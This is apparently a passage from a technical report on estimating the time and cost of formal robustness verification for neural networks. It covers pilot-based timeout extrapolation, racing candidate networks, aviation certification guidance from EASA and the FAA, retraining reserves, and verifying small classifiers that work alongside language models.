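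A pilot that stops at 1,000 seconds contains no information about what happens at 10,000, except that the unsolved share cannot rise. Suppose 60% of the undecided instances are still unsolved after 100 seconds and 48% after 1,000. At least three simple curves fit both numbers exactly:

| Assumption about the search after 100 seconds | Unsolved at 1,000 s | Unsolved at 10,000 s |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining instances are out of reach after 1,000 seconds | 48% | 48% |
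| Each tenfold increase in time solves a fifth of what remains | 48% | 38% |
| The verifier solves a constant fraction of what remains every second | 48% | 5% |

More pilot runs with the same cutoff would give a more precise estimate of the 48% but wouldn't help choose between the last three numbers. Fitting a standard statistical distribution to the data doesn't avoid the problem, because the choice of distribution then determines the forecast.

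Raising the cutoff to 10,000 seconds would bring the total time for the wide network's 1,433 hard images to between 398 and 3,981 hours. It would be near 398 hours if they all finished just after 1,000 seconds, and 3,981 hours if none finished before the cutoff.

The only remedy is to run some of the timeouts for longer. Rerunning 20 of them, chosen at random, with a cutoff of 10,000 seconds would take at most 56 hours. If none finished, the user could conclude with 95% confidence that the longer cutoff would solve fewer than 14% of the timeouts, or about 200 images, and so raise the proved share by at most two percentage points. Only seven of the 55 timeouts that Li and Nguyen reran with a longer limit finished, so it would not be surprising if few of the 20 did.

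### From hours to money

If a GPU machine rents for $2.176 an hour, the Amazon price used earlier to compare verifiers, the timeouts on the wide network cost $866 and those on all six networks cost $1,810. The 476-hour budget comes to $1,036, and the unscreened pilot's standard error of 69 hours corresponds to $150. Cloud prices change and differ between regions and contracts, so a real budget should use a current quote for the machine that ran the pilot. Each extra dollar per hour adds $832 to the cost of the six networks' timeouts.

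These are small sums for an engineering project, but the waiting time can be a bigger problem. On one machine, 832 hours is nearly five weeks. The instances are independent, so 20 machines could finish in about 42 hours for the same price. Discounted machines that the provider may reclaim at any moment also suit this work, because an interruption loses at most 17 minutes per run with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds.

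A user can also budget without a pilot if the cutoff is short enough. Excluding start-up and failed runs, verification time cannot exceed the number of undecided instances multiplied by the cutoff. For 3,000 images with a 1,000-second cutoff, this limit is 833 hours, nearly twice the estimate from the pilot. With a 60-second cutoff, it is 50 hours, and a user who can accept the unanswered cases may as well skip the pilot.

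### Racing several networks

A team with several trained networks often needs to certify only the best one, so a full campaign on every candidate would waste most of the budget. *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing* (König, Hoos and van Rijn, 2024) proposes a race between the candidates. In each round, the verifier attempts one more image on every remaining network, and only the networks with the most proofs so far advance to the next round. A timeout counts the same as a counterexample or a wrong classification, since none of them adds a proof.

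Verification of each network starts with the image on which that network's prediction margin is smallest. Images with small margins are more likely to have counterexamples, so a weak network tends to fail early.

The experiments used 100 images per network and a limit of one hour per instance. The times below are total verification hours.

| Candidates | Verifier and ε | Every network in full | Race | Speed-up |
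|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 digit classifiers | VeriNet, 0.04 | 1,380.93 | 12.83 | 108 |
| 27 CIFAR-10 classifiers | α,β-CROWN, 0.008 | 558.44 | 13.18 | 42 |

In both cases, the race with sorted images picked a network with the highest proved share. With the images in random order, the race on the CIFAR-10 networks always picked a worse one. F-Race, an older and more cautious method that drops a network only when a statistical test finds it significantly worse than the best, took longer than the sorted race.

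The speed-ups probably depend heavily on the choice of candidates. According to König, the verifier proved no images for 12 of the 31 digit classifiers and 15 of the 27 CIFAR-10 classifiers, so these dropped out as soon as any other candidate had a proof. A team comparing ten versions of one well-trained network would probably save less.

The rule can also discard the better network. Suppose network A fails on its first image but would pass the other 99, while network B passes its first image and 59 others. The race discards A after one round. This did not happen in the two experiments, but a cautious team could keep every network that is within two or three proofs of the leader.

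A race between networks counts only proofs, so it favours networks that are easy to verify, even over a network that would be more robust if the verifier could resolve every timeout. This bias is acceptable for certification because an image without a proof gets no certificate anyway.

The winning network still needs its own campaign, preferably on images that the race didn't use. A network that comes first out of 30 usually does so partly by luck in which images were used, so its proved share on those images will tend to be too high.

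### What aviation regulators ask for

A certification campaign has to produce evidence that the authority will accept. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, known as ForMuLA. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the evidence that developers trained and checked a machine-learning system carefully enough to rely on it. The project applied formal verification and supporting statistical methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Ground crews use the estimates to plan maintenance.

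The report covers data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and recommends no particular tool. EASA says it identifies some formal methods as an efficient way to meet certain certification objectives. In a presentation on Collins's work, Cofer (2023) calls them an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is weaker than an accepted one. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) note that aviation guidance encourages formal methods, both during training and when checking the finished model.

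ForMuLA names scalability as the main technical obstacle, especially for networks with many inputs, but it may no longer be an obstacle for small networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 62 instances of the Collins remaining-life benchmark, with a median time of about one second. For a network like that, formulating and justifying the properties will probably cost far more than the computation.

EASA is still developing the European rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the third issue of its AI guidance, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including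 systems that operate without a human present (EASA, 2026).

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states the general principle that effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. The paper suggests that authorities ask how the applicant verified the model's robustness, but it doesn't set a perturbation size, a number of instances or a tolerable share of timeouts. An applicant should therefore agree on these with the authority before paying for a campaign.

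The same paper states that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A neural network verifier is ordinary software, but an authority could reasonably ask whether its proofs have been independently checked too. Ladner and colleagues describe machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, so for now the check may have to be done by running a second verifier. The second verifier may be slow on instances that the first solved quickly, so it needs its own pilot.

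Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) wrote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on assuring a machine-learning system that helps align aircraft with a runway. They base their assurance argument on "overarching properties", a small set of general requirements for the whole system. For an applicant who needs approval in both the United States and Europe, one set of proofs may not fit both arguments.

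### A reserve for doing it again

Retraining changes the weights, so the old proofs don't apply to the new network. The second issue of the EASA guidance, from 2024, lists the objectives an applicant must address again after various changes. If a developer reuses a model in a new application or changes the development environment, the objectives for training and verifying the model apply again. If only the platform running the finished model changes, most of the evidence about the trained model can carry over, but all the implementation objectives apply again. Raising the required assurance level can add further objectives.

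For the 431-hour example, a team that expects to retrain twice should budget about 1,290 hours, or $2,800 at the earlier price. Each new version also needs a new pilot, since the timeout rate may have changed. A new platform can require new proofs if it uses a different numerical precision and the certificate has to cover rounding.

The reserve should also include time for failures. Crashes and unsupported operations tend to show up in the pilot, so a user can budget for them based on the share of the pilot's time they took. A soundness bug in the verifier is harder to plan for, because it might invalidate the whole campaign. Saving the exact software version and every result file makes it possible to repeat only the affected runs.

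### What a language-model laboratory can budget for

A laboratory that builds large language models can use this procedure for small networks that work alongside them, such as the two classifiers in the SafeNLP benchmark. Ladner and colleagues explain that one recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises questions that seek medical advice. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. A classifier like this could screen the inputs to a chatbot.

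To create each property, the benchmark's developers reworded a sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, by changing characters and words or by asking another language model for a paraphrase. They drew the smallest box containing the numbers representing all the rewordings, and the verifier has to show that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. With a limit of 20 seconds per property, verifying 1,080 properties takes at most six hours, or about $13, and verifying 100,000 takes at most 556 hours, or about $1,200.

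The guarantee covers only the small classifier, not the model that converts sentences into numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. A laboratory can therefore budget for a certificate that the filter behaves correctly inside the boxes, but it needs ordinary testing to measure how often real questions fall inside them.

A team can also run pilots on very small transformers, such as the competition's vision transformers. Their 200 instances take at most 5.6 hours at 100 seconds each. The team can check single layers of GPT-2 too, as Ladner and Althoff did, but those checks don't cover the whole model.

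For a complete proof about a full-size language model, the procedure fails at the pilot. If all 200 runs time out, the estimated cost is the number of instances multiplied by the cutoff, with a standard error of zero. The laboratory would know exactly what it would spend but have no evidence that any cutoff would produce a proof. Many runs would probably run out of memory before reaching the cutoff. The existing certificates for all of GPT-2 rely on a safety multiplier that their developers chose by testing, so a laboratory that wants similar certificates should include them in its testing budget.
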